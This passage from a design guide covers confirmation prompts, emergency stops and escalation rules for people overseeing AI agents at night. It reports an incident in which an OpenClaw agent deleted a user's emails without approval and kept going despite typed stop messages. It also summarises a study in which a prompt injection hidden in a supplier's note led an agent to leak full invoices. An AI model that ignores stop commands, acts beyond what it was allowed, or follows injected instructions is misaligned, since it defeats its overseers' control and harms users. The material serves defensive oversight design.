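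The officer later stated in writing that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the attack was real. Wiley noted that investigators had been unable to interview him, so they couldn't rule out that he had known it was a drill and chosen the wrong template. In its final report, the FCC accepted that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, the prompt only had him confirm an action he intended, and three more prompts like it would not have stopped him.

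The city of Monterey Park, California, made the other kind of error when it meant to send a test alert but sent a live one, according to *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security. A prompt with "LIVE" in large letters might well have caught this slip. The city's software also couldn't cancel the alert.

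### What each way of asking catches

Different forms of confirmation interrupt different errors. Much of the table below is inferred from how each form works, so a team should check it with its own users and phones.

| Form | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost to a tired person on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A stray touch, if the two buttons are in different places | A wrong target or a wrong belief | Almost none, so it quickly becomes routine |
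| Typing the target's name | A wrong target | A wrong belief about the right target | Slow typing in the dark, with corrections |
| Press and hold | A stray touch or an accidental double tap | A wrong target or a wrong belief | A few seconds; harder with gloves or in a moving vehicle |
| Enforced wait | An error that the person notices within the wait | An error that nothing on the screen reveals | Lost time, and a chance to drift off |
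| Second person | A wrong belief that the second person doesn't share | A wrong belief that both share | Another person's sleep, and minutes of delay |

If a yes-or-no prompt puts the "yes" button where the person has just tapped, an accidental double tap confirms the action before they can read the question. Moving the button fixes that problem but doesn't help if the person has already decided to tap "yes".

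If a confirmation prompt shows the target's name and asks the person to copy it, typing only makes the person more likely to read the name. If the prompt leaves the name out and asks the person to supply it, the system can compare what the person meant with what the command will affect. The GitLab engineer would have typed "db2", and the system could have told him that he was on db1.

The second version works only when the person chose the target. When an agent proposes a deletion, the overseer may have no target in mind and can only copy the text shown. The word to type should then name what the company stands to lose, such as "orders", rather than be a server's technical name. A short word also takes less effort to type correctly. If, for illustration, each keystroke has a 2 per cent chance of error, a 20-character name has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a six-letter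 word has an 11 per cent chance.

When a user presses and holds a button to confirm an action, the phone should time the hold itself and send one message at the end. Otherwise, a gap in the connection could interrupt the hold. A hold proves only that a finger stayed on the screen, and with practice it can become automatic, as holding down a dead man's handle can for a train driver.

An enforced wait can come before the button becomes active or between the press and its effect. The GitLab engineer noticed his error only after he had acted, which supports putting the wait after the press, though this is only one case. A wait before the press helps just after waking, because it gives sleep inertia some time to wear off. When the disk is filling, however, either wait uses up time that the engineer may need.

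Applied to the two cases, the forms would probably have had these effects:

| Form | GitLab, 2017 | Hawaii, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Little; the engineer meant to delete a directory | None; the officer passed one |
| Typing the name | Good chance of stopping it, if the system hid the server's name | None if he believed in the attack; some chance if he chose the wrong template |
| Press and hold | None | None |
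| Wait before the effect | Good chance of stopping it, unless he noticed only because files were disappearing | Some chance, if a loud countdown had warned his colleagues |
| Second person | Good chance, if the person had checked the server or knew the copying program | Would have stopped it, in the FCC's judgement |

In a real attack, a countdown before Hawaii's alert went out would have left people less time to reach shelter. When an action can't wait, preparing a correction beforehand is more useful than a delay. Hawaii's emergency management agency has since created a template for correcting a false alert.

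At PocketOS, any of these forms of confirmation would have helped only if the service that carried out the deletion had required it. Even then, someone who thought the volume was unused might have typed its name correctly and deleted the backups along with it. Storing the backups separately would have limited the loss regardless of what that person believed.

### Warnings that people keep reading

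Every form of confirmation gets weaker with repetition. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners, and a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because respondents were judging their own behaviour.

Studies of computer warnings show that design can slow this process. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed data on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers may have had different kinds of users, so design may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that people do not ignore every warning.

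Changing a warning's appearance also helps. Vance and colleagues, who followed people through a working week in one experiment, ran a second for three weeks using permission warnings on phones. People heeded fewer warnings as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. But random changes to a prompt for a destructive action could make a tired person hunt for the "refuse" button. It is safer to keep the buttons in place and vary the content to reflect real differences between requests.

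A prompt can also direct attention to the one detail that matters. In 2013, a team led by Cristian Bravo-Lillo tested security dialogs with *attractors*, features that draw the eye to an important field or block the dangerous choice until the person has dealt with that field. In one experiment, people answered the same dialog repeatedly while the field contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared there. People whose dialogs blocked the choice were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with an ordinary dialog.

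This result supports asking for the word "orders" before a deletion, because typing it delays the deletion and draws attention to what will be lost. But the experiment lasted only one session, and people might learn to type the word without thinking if they had to do it every night. The best protection is to require a typed word only rarely. If the shop required one for all 60 of its current requests, people would soon type it as automatically as they answer "yes".

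### What the prompt should state

A confirmation step can't help anyone who doesn't know what they are confirming. In the file study, 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts that gave people too little information to decide. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. One or both of these problems appeared in 105 reports. A simple change to a file can produce a long chain of commands on the screen. In one example, the prompt also included an option to approve all later commands of that type, which would have allowed edits to any file.

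Practitioners differ in how carefully they read such prompts. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skim them and 21 per cent approve by default. About a third check which file the request names. However, 77 per cent look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23 per cent would never let an agent delete anything. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete his computer's main disk, the C drive. When a deletion is justified, he prefers to do it himself.

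The practitioners also distinguished between deleting something they could easily restore and making a change they couldn't reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that prompts state whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when the user can't. It also recommends letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach, so that they can rule out the other routes too. People may overstate how carefully they read prompts, but these recommendations don't depend on the exact percentages.

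*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a prompt gives people more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from.

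Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The first described the action briefly, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a statement of the consequence, with links to the supporting events.

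| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. It is unclear whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjustment for other differences, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the stated consequence than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on several linked steps, the two prompts did equally well, with 7 of 30 harmful requests approved. A single sentence may be too short to explain those steps.

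Stating the consequence also saves a tired reader from having to piece the events together. Hossain and colleagues didn't test tired people, though, and their participants found both of the fuller prompts much more demanding than the short description. The fuller prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests.

Harmful requests are rare at the shop. If the prompt stated the consequence instead of giving a short description, and the engineer's error rates matched the volunteers', she would wrongly refuse about 17 more harmless requests in every 300 and stop 0.3 more harmful ones. The longer prompt would also add about 17 minutes a night for 60 requests, but less than one minute for the three that remain under the new rules. A full statement of the consequences is therefore worth the extra time and wrong refusals for a database deletion, but not for restarting a service.

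The volunteers saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to produce them. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The misses are worrying because a prompt without a warning looks reassuring. The unknowns do less harm if the prompt shows what is missing. Hossain and colleagues also want each approval to apply only to the exact command on the screen, so the agent has to ask again if any detail changes.

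*Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people had written in advance stopped less overreach than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer. For most actions, the rule people had chosen was "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions.

### When a second person adds nothing

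A two-person rule requires two people to agree before an action takes effect. It is the only form of confirmation that can correct a mistaken belief, because the second person may know better. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a US Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, since only one person had believed the attack was real.

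That judgement depends on a second officer noticing what the first missed, which the rule can't guarantee. Three officers heard the same recording on the same speakerphone, and two of them happened to notice the word "exercise". If the recording had left it out, a second officer would probably have approved the alert too.

Suppose that each of two people misses a danger with probability *q*, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

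*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

If each of two people has a probability *q* = 0.2 of missing the danger and they judge independently, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 12 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 per cent if they always make the same errors, in which case the second person adds nothing. Sharing the job can also make each person less careful. If each misses the danger 45 per cent of the time because the other is also checking, the pair does no better than one careful person, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

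Two people can make the same mistake for several reasons. They may read the same faulty summary, or the first may call the second and give away the answer, as in "It's only old backups, can you approve it?" A junior colleague may not want to contradict a senior one. At the shop, both engineers will have just woken up. One person may even hold both passwords.

Routine also weakens the two-person rule. After the false alert, Hawaii's agency began to require two officers for every alert and every test. This gives the officers practice and ensures that a mislabelled test also needs a second approval. But because most of what they approve will be harmless, the second approval could become as automatic as the first. The agency also asked its supplier to separate the test and live versions more clearly, which would help even if both officers were inattentive.

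To be useful, the second person should see the original records and answer before learning what the first person decided. The prompt can ask a factual question, such as "When did a customer last use this database?", instead of asking for agreement. It also helps if the second person knows things the first doesn't. At GitLab, the absent colleague could have explained that the copying program was only waiting, which nobody in the conversation knew. The shop's database specialist would be the best second checker, so a deletion should wait until she starts at 07:00 if it can.

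### A prompt for 03:07

Suppose that the engineer paused the nightly reports at 03:05, so the disk will last until 04:50. Two minutes later, the agent asks to delete a database on the same server, which it describes as an unused copy. The gate's rules send this request to a person. The first screen could look like this:

> **The agent wants to delete the live orders database.** It hasn't deleted anything yet.
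>
> **The shop would stop taking orders for at least 4 hours.** It would also lose about 1,250 orders placed since midnight. Nobody could recover them.
>
> The agent calls this an unused copy. **The server's records disagree:** a customer's order arrived at 03:06.
>
> **You have time.** The disk will last until 04:50. If you don't answer, the database stays.
>
> **Keep the database**
> **Keep it, and don't let the agent delete any database tonight**
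> **Show other ways to make room**
>
> *Continue to deletion*

Only the last choice leads to a second screen:

> **Delete the live orders database?**
>
> To continue, type what the shop will lose: **orders**
>
> The second engineer must also agree. He will see the server's records but not your answer.
>
> If you both agree, the system will disconnect the database immediately and erase it 15 minutes later. Either of you can cancel until then.
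>
> **Go back**
> *Ask the second engineer*

The first screen is meant to catch mistakes. It first identifies the database from the server's records, and shows the agent's description beside the record that contradicts it. If the server had no record of recent use, the line would read "Last use unknown", and the system would hold the deletion until morning. The second button prevents the agent from attempting the same deletion another way.

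The second screen is mainly meant to prevent slips. "Go back" is where the thumb rests, and the button that continues is smaller, further away and inactive until the engineer has typed a six-letter word, which takes her a few seconds. Calling her colleague wakes him, but a wrong deletion would close the shop for four hours. His phone shows the records but not her answer, so his judgement is more independent.

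The last 15 minutes are for catching errors that both of them miss. Once the system disconnects the database, customers can't place orders, so the shop's monitoring will raise an alarm while the data still exists. If the database really were an unused copy, disconnecting it would affect nothing, and the disk space would be free well before 04:50.

The four-hour figure should come from a restore the company has carried out, and the date of that restore should be one tap away. GitLab's engineers also thought they had working backups, but when they looked for them, they found an empty folder.

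## Stopping the agent with a single action

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched on her phone as an agent emptied her inbox, and she could not stop it. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message, on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the conversation, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait.

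Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduced a Meta executive's account of trying to stop her OpenClaw agent, along with the messages she sent it. At 18:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and a comment in one of its commands described a plan to keep looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer to end the processes. By then the agent had binned or archived hundreds of emails, according to the admission quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

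### Why the messages did not work

The story rests on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real, but the program's code makes it believable. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, shows that six words could previously end a run (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), as could the command "/stop". Capital letters made no difference, but the word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" counted as ordinary conversation and would not have halted the agent as "STOP" would.

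OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), which reproduces the project's documentation of 16 January, describes the default setting at that time. The software collected ordinary messages that arrived during a run and gave them to the agent together once the run ended. If Yue had kept the default, the agent would have read her last message only after it had finished deleting.

The project responded within days by adding "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to its list of stop phrases. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also mention "do not do that" and stop words in nine other languages. Exclamation marks at the end no longer matter. OpenClaw later changed the default for ordinary messages. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, they now reach the agent during the run, after the tools it is already using have finished. The agent still has to read such a message, understand it and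 comply.

These changes would have worked for Yue, but the next person may type something else. The message must still match a phrase exactly, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* does not list "stop deleting my emails". It also does not list "wait", which worked in February. With looser matching, the agent might halt whenever somebody mentioned a bus stop. A button that only stops the agent avoids both problems.

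### What the control needs

Factory machines have long had emergency stops, and the international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out the principles for designing them. It doesn't cover software agents, but most of its rules carry over.

| Stop control for an agent | ISO's rule for a machine |
|---|---|
| The agent does not have to read or accept the stop | The stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode |
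| It works from every device the overseer carries | The stop is available and working at all times |
| One press is enough, with no confirmation | A single human action starts it, and the person need not consider the effects first |
| The label makes clear what will stop | People can identify which machinery each device controls |
| The screen reports when the stop has taken effect | – |
| Restarting takes a separate act | Someone must reset the stop by hand, and the reset does not start the machine |

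The channel that carries the stop command matters most. The command should go to a program outside the agent that can halt it even when the agent is busy or has misunderstood its task. Yue's stop messages went through the same channel as her questions, so the software first had to tell them apart.

*Every device* includes a locked phone. Yue could write to the agent from her phone, but the only control that worked was on another machine. The online shop engineer's laptop is at the office, so at 03:00 she can't use a control that needs a laptop. A stop button on the lock screen would let anyone who picks up the phone halt the agent, but that risk is reasonable if restarting requires her password.

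Confirmation steps protect against actions that nobody can undo. Stopping the agent should be reversible, so it should not need one. Under ISO's rule, the person pressing the button need not consider the effects, because the designer must do so beforehand. This suits someone who has just woken up. ISO addresses accidental presses through the button's position and a protective surround. On a phone, empty space around the button serves the same purpose.

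*Misspelling* is a problem only where the overseer has to use words, as over text message or radio. In that case, the program should accept near misses such as "stpo" and any short message that begins with "stop". *Panic Stop*, the documentation of another agent project called GoClaw, describes a control that also accepts "stop stop stop", which a frightened person might well type. But users can switch this control off, which conflicts with ISO's rule that a stop must always be available.

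The label on the stop control needs care because "stop" means different things in different tools. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, "/stop" ends all background processes. In OpenClaw, it ends the current run, and stopping background processes takes a separate command. Someone who used both tools could easily stop the wrong part of the work. A label such as "Stop everything this agent is doing" is longer, but users have less to remember.

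*The report* that the agent has stopped has no counterpart in the ISO rules above, perhaps because a machine's operator can usually see or hear it stop. The engineer has to rely on her phone. The report must come from the program that halted the agent, because an agent can report that it has stopped while one of its processes is still running.

Software can easily restart an agent that someone meant to stop. Many servers run a program that automatically restarts anything that has ended, which is useful after a crash but dangerous after a deliberate stop. OpenClaw's recovery system ends certain stalled runs and then tries once to continue them. The software therefore has to record whether a person or a fault ended the run, and restart only after a fault.

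### What has to happen after the press

An agent's work may be spread over several programs and servers, so ending one process may leave much of it running. At the shop, the gate that checks each action is the best place to begin, because every command already passes through it.

1. *Refuse new actions.* The gate rejects everything from this agent, including actions that it would normally allow.
2. *Cancel queued jobs, then end the active run.* OpenClaw follows this order because a queue that is still running could start the next job in a half-stopped session. Jobs that the agent has scheduled for later must go too.
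3. *Halt subordinate agents and background processes.* OpenClaw's "/stop" ends any sub-agents that the run has started and reports how many there were. To end a background process, however, the user has to ask the agent to run a command, so this part of the stop still depends on the agent reading a message.
4. *Deal with the action in progress.* The program either lets it finish or abandons it, by a rule that the designer has set for that type of action.
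5. *Withdraw credentials.* These are the passwords and keys that let the agent act on other systems. Without them, a process that has survived the earlier steps can't do much.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials first would be simpler, but an agent that loses access halfway through a change may be unable to undo the first half. A separate recovery program should keep its own credentials so it can undo partial changes. Even then, withdrawing credentials can't cancel a request that another system has already accepted. If the agent has asked a hosting company to delete a server, the company may still delete it after the agent loses access.

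The choice between finishing and abandoning depends on which leaves less damage.

| Action in progress at the shop | What the stop does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | Abandons it at once | Each further second loses more |
| Copying a backup | Abandons it and marks the copy as incomplete | The original is intact |
| Restarting a service | Lets it finish, for up to a minute | A half-started service is no use to customers |
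| Updating a web server | Lets it finish, and keeps the server out of service | A half-installed program may fail unpredictably |
| Changing several linked database records | Abandons it, and the database restores the old values | Some of the records would otherwise contradict the others |

Any action the agent is allowed to finish after the engineer stops it needs a time limit. Otherwise an agent stuck in an "update" could keep going indefinitely.

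### Pause, stop and return to a safe state

Cutting the power to a machine can injure somebody. A magnetic chuck holds metal in place while a machine works on it, and if the magnet lost power, the metal could fly off. ISO therefore notes that such equipment may have to keep running after an emergency stop. It also allows two categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts, and a category 1 stop slows the machine under control before removing power. The designer chooses between them in advance by assessing the risks.

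Software has similar hazards. If the shop's agent halts while moving traffic between servers, some customers may reach a server that isn't ready. If it halts while making room on the main database's disk, the disk keeps filling until the shop stops taking orders. An abrupt halt is safest when the agent is the only source of danger, which is rarely true during an incident.

A *pause* prevents new actions but keeps the agent's plan, queue and credentials, so one tap can resume the work. It suits an overseer who is unsure and wants to investigate. Replit's programming agent has a pause button that halts the current work and lets the user send a message ahead of any in the queue.

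A *stop* ends the run and withdraws the agent's authority. Anyone who wants the work to continue has to start it again deliberately. Stopping is the right response when the agent has misunderstood its task, because resuming would bring back the same misunderstanding.

A *return to a safe state* adds a short sequence of steps that leaves the surroundings in order. At the shop, the recovery program would test the ten web servers that are out of service for the update, return any healthy ones to service and leave the others alone. It would leave the nightly reports as the engineer had set them, since restarting them would make the disk fill faster. The agent itself shouldn't carry out these steps, because the engineer has just rejected its judgement.

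Someone who has just woken up should not have to choose among the three. The large button should always stop the agent and then start the recovery program. A smaller pause button can be available elsewhere for calmer moments. If the recovery program fails, the agent must stay stopped and the screen must show what is unfinished.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from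 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

An agent that maintains an online shop's servers probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 14 would not bind the shop. Article 14 also leaves most of the design open. For example, it sets no maximum delay and doesn't require the control to work from a phone. Machine builders have more specific guidance, because BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition of ISO 13850, links the standard to the emergency-stop requirement of the EU's Machinery Directive. A builder who follows the standard can, within its scope, presume that the machine meets that requirement.

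### How much the agent does before it stops

The number of actions that an agent completes after it starts to go wrong is

*actions completed* = *rate* × (*notice* + *reach* + *transmit* + *halt*).

*Notice* is the time until the overseer realises that something is wrong, and *reach* is the time to find and press the control. *Transmit* is the time the command takes to arrive. *Halt* is the time from its arrival until the agent's last action ends.

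Suppose that at 03:12 the shop's agent starts putting a faulty setting on the web servers, at a rate of one server every three seconds. The engineer is looking at her phone. She notices after ten seconds, including the six it takes for the picture to reach her. The times here and below are assumptions, except for the connection's known delays and the 15 minutes the second engineer needs to get to his laptop.

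| How the stop happens | Notice | Reach | Transmit | Halt | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She presses a button on the screen | 10 s | 2 s | 6 s | 3 s | 7 |
| She opens a chat and types a command | 10 s | 20 s | 6 s | 3 s | 13 |
| She presses the button as the link drops for 30 seconds | 10 s | 2 s | 36 s | 3 s | 17 |
| An alarm has to wake her first | 90 s | 2 s | 6 s | 3 s | About 34 |
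| The second engineer has to get to his laptop | 10 s | 900 s | 0 s | 3 s | About 304 |

Replacing the typed command with a button prevents six of the agent's actions, and making the stop available on the phone prevents almost 300. A faster halt would prevent one at most. Even with the quickest stop, seven servers already have the faulty setting. The gate lets the agent change only ten web servers before it has to ask. The agent reaches that limit after 30 seconds, so in every other row of the table the gate stops it before the engineer does. ISO likewise treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never as a substitute for them.

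The number of actions the agent takes during each of the four delays is proportional to its rate, so slowing the agent helps however it is stopped. At one action every nine seconds, the seven actions in the first row would fall to two. The night's 900 actions would take two and a quarter hours instead of 45 minutes, which still fits easily in the shop's twelve-hour night. The agent could return to full speed for urgent repairs.

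Counting actions can understate the harm, because one command may affect many things. Yue's agent was deleting email in bulk. At GitLab, the engineer interrupted a single deletion within a second or two and still lost nearly all the data. No stop button is quick enough to prevent this, so destructive actions need a block or a confirmation step before they run.

The delays also affect what the engineer sees. After she presses the button, the command takes six seconds to arrive, the halt takes three and the report takes another six to come back. For 15 seconds she can't know whether the stop has worked. The screen should show "Stopping: not yet confirmed" during that time, and a second press should do no harm. Then it might read:

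> **The agent stopped at 03:12:21.** It can't start anything new.
>
> Since 03:12 it has changed a setting on 7 web servers.
> **Restore the old setting** (takes 5 minutes)
>
> 10 other web servers are out of service. The system is testing them.
>
> **The main database's disk is still filling.** It will be full at 04:50.

The button to restart the agent is on another screen. If no confirmation arrives within 30 seconds, the phone should keep resending the stop command and offer to call the second engineer, who may have a better connection.

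### Controls that stop the machine when the person does nothing

All these stops depend on somebody noticing a problem and acting. Railways also use controls that stop the train unless the driver keeps doing something. A dead-man control is a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold in position. A vigilance device signals the driver at intervals, typically with a light and then a sound, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

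Both work well when the driver lets go, but a driver who is unfit to drive can still hold a pedal down. In 2003, a train left the track at high speed near Waterfall in New South Wales after its driver apparently had a heart attack. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the dead-man pedal in position.

Drowsiness is harder to detect than collapse. In November 2016, shortly after six in the morning, a tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in south London, killing seven people. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch thought the driver had probably lost awareness for a time while he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep, a few seconds of involuntary sleep. The tram's dead-man control did not intervene. The accident adds to the doubt raised by Bosch and colleagues' simulator study about whether using such a control shows that a driver is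 paying attention.

An agent's permission to work can be set to run out unless something renews it. For routine work at the shop, the renewal should not depend on the engineer pressing an "Are you still there?" button, because the engineer has to sleep. Instead, the gate could let the agent work only while a regular signal reaches the gate from the program that handles stops. If that program crashes, nobody would be able to stop the agent, so the loss of the signal halts it. Emergency-stop circuits on machines commonly follow the same principle, so that a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

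The engineer's presence matters more during a risky operation that she has agreed to watch. Her phone can then renew the agent's permission automatically while it is connected and the relevant screen is open. If each permission lasted 20 seconds, the longest gaps in her connection would halt the agent needlessly, but a 60-second permission lets the agent take up to 20 actions after losing contact with her. Automatic renewal shows only that the phone is on, so she should still have to approve each step that could do serious harm.

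### When nobody answers

An overseer may be asleep, in a tunnel or busy with another alarm, so the system needs a rule for what to do when they don't respond. Most importantly, it must never treat silence as permission for a destructive action. What it does instead depends on whether the facts could change and whether delay does harm.

A request can *wait* when neither is likely. Deleting a spare web server is as sensible at 09:00 as at 03:00. A request should *expire* when the facts behind it may go out of date. If the engineer doesn't answer the request to delete the live orders database within 15 minutes, it lapses, and the agent has to ask again with current information. Her approvals should expire as well, so that a "yes" held up by a bad connection doesn't take effect an hour later. OpenClaw applies a similar rule to users' instructions. If the central program stops before delivering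 a queued message, the message appears as interrupted after the restart, and the user has to send it again.

A problem has to *pass to someone else* when it gets worse while nobody acts. The full set of rules for the shop could be:

| Situation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to delete one web server, or an old backup with newer copies elsewhere | The request waits until morning |
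| The agent wants to delete a database | The request expires after 15 minutes, and the database stays |
| The engineer has approved an action, but it has not begun | The approval expires after 2 minutes |
| The main database's disk is filling | The system calls the second engineer after 5 minutes |
| Neither engineer has responded after 10 minutes | The system pauses the nightly reports and keeps calling both |

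If nobody answers the first call at 03:00, the second engineer's phone rings at 03:05, and he can be at his laptop by 03:20. If he doesn't respond either, the system pauses the reports at 03:10, and the disk lasts until 04:40 instead of 03:40. The system may pause the reports without a reply because someone can undo the pause in five minutes. The company could also let the system pause them at 03:00 without asking anyone, and should if late reports never cause trouble.

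Answering the phone must not count as dealing with the problem. Someone who has just woken may tap "I'm on it" and fall asleep again, and an ordinary paging system would then stop calling. At the shop, that tap should give the engineer only five more minutes. If she has neither chosen an option nor opened the details by then, the system calls her colleague and tells them both that the decision is now his.

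## Directing a capable agent with few inputs

If the engineer stops the agent, the shop's disk keeps filling until somebody decides what to do. She can manage a few taps on her phone at 03:00. To give a full instruction, she would have to work out which jobs to pause, which files to move and which server to move them to, then spend minutes typing it. A few taps can still direct complicated work if something else supplies the details she leaves out.

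### What a few responses can hold steady

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a controller needs, in his law of requisite variety. By *variety* he meant the number of states something can take. A cooling system is a small example of the law.

Suppose sunshine warms a room to between 0 and 8 whole degrees above its target temperature, which makes nine possible disturbances. A person has a cooler with three settings, which remove 0, 3 or 6 degrees. However she uses them, the nine disturbances will lead to at least 9 / 3 = 3 different final temperatures. At best, the room ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too warm.

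If the room also has an automatic cooler that removes 0, 1 or 2 degrees, the person still has only three settings, but the two coolers together have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. She makes the broad adjustment and the automatic cooler makes the fine one, so the room can reach its target unless it gets more than 8 degrees too warm. At 9 degrees too warm, both coolers at full power leave it one degree above the target.

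Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, *V*(*R*) that of the responses and *V*(*E*) that of the outcomes, all measured as logarithms. *K* is the variety that a buffer absorbs, as thick walls would by keeping some of the heat out. With logarithms to base 2, the nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 and the three settings 1.58, so the outcomes keep a variety of at least 1.58. The automatic cooler doubles *V*(*R*), and the remainder falls to zero.

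At the shop, the engineer and the agent together supply the responses. Spare capacity is a buffer, so customers don't notice when ten of the 200 web servers are out of service. The gate's rules limit what the agent may absorb.

Directing an agent takes both enough possible responses and the ability to pick the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web's entry *Law of Requisite Variety* adds that the information available limits how well anyone can choose. A hundred buttons wouldn't help the engineer if neither she nor the agent knew what was filling the disk.

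Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers overlook options. The warning is fair because many real responses work against several problems. Pausing every job that can wait, for example, helps whether the reports, a search index or a runaway log is filling the disk. The counting works in the cooling example because a given setting never produces the same temperature from two different disturbances. Designers should look for responses that address several problems before adding more buttons.

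### How much one answer tells the agent

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of the answers is "yes", an answer carries on average at most

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. The approval and rejection rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code give two of the rows below.

| Kind of answer | Most information per answer |
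|---|---|
| Yes or no, equally often | 1 bit |
| Response to a work plan, 39% rejected | 0.96 bits |
| Response to a permission prompt, 97% approved | 0.19 bits |
| Response to one of the shop's present requests, 299 in 300 approved | 0.03 bits |
| Choice among three options, equally often | 1.58 bits |

These are upper limits because the agent can sometimes predict the answer from the request, and a predictable answer gives it less information. Sixty perfect answers would use up the shop engineer's attention for the night and give the agent less than 2 bits in total, about as much information as one choice among four equally likely options.

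The calculation gives a limit on how much information the person can send to the agent, but it doesn't measure the quality of her judgement. An engineer who studies the records for ten minutes and one who taps without reading can send the same "yes". Somebody who rejected 39 per cent of plans at random would also send 0.96 bits per answer, but none of that information would be about the plans. A rare answer can also matter a great deal, because it may prevent the loss of a database. When 97 per cent of the answers are "yes", a single "no" carries 5.1 bits, over a hundred times as much as a "yes".

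However, an engineer who answers "no" hasn't told the agent what to do instead. If there are 1,000 reasonable ways to deal with the disk, singling one out takes about 10 bits. Refusing one plan leaves 999, whereas choosing one of three equally large groups of plans leaves about 333. The agent then has to choose among those 333 itself, so the designer should group plans whose differences don't matter to the engineer.

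### Spacecraft docking after a night without sleep

The alternative is for the person to supply every detail. In an extreme example, a pilot docking a spacecraft by hand has to control six kinds of movement. The left hand moves the craft up and down, sideways, and forwards and backwards, while the right hand turns it about three axes.

For *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance in a manual spacecraft docking task* (2024), Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues had 62 people manually dock a simulated spacecraft at the German Aerospace Center in Cologne. Most were students, and none had used the simulator before. Each did one session after an eight-hour night's sleep and another after about 24 hours awake, in random order.

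The task had five levels. At level 1, participants controlled one kind of movement, and at level 2 they controlled two. Level 3 required both hands to steady the craft at a safe distance from the station. Level 4 added the approach and docking, and level 5 added a curved flight around the station. Every session started at level 4, and the software then chose harder or easier trials according to the participant's score.

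On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.78 after sleep and 0.74 after the night awake. The difference was significant only at the harder levels, 4 and 5, where participants had to carry out a whole docking manoeuvre. The average level reached was 3.5 after sleep and 3.3 after the night awake, a difference that could easily be chance.

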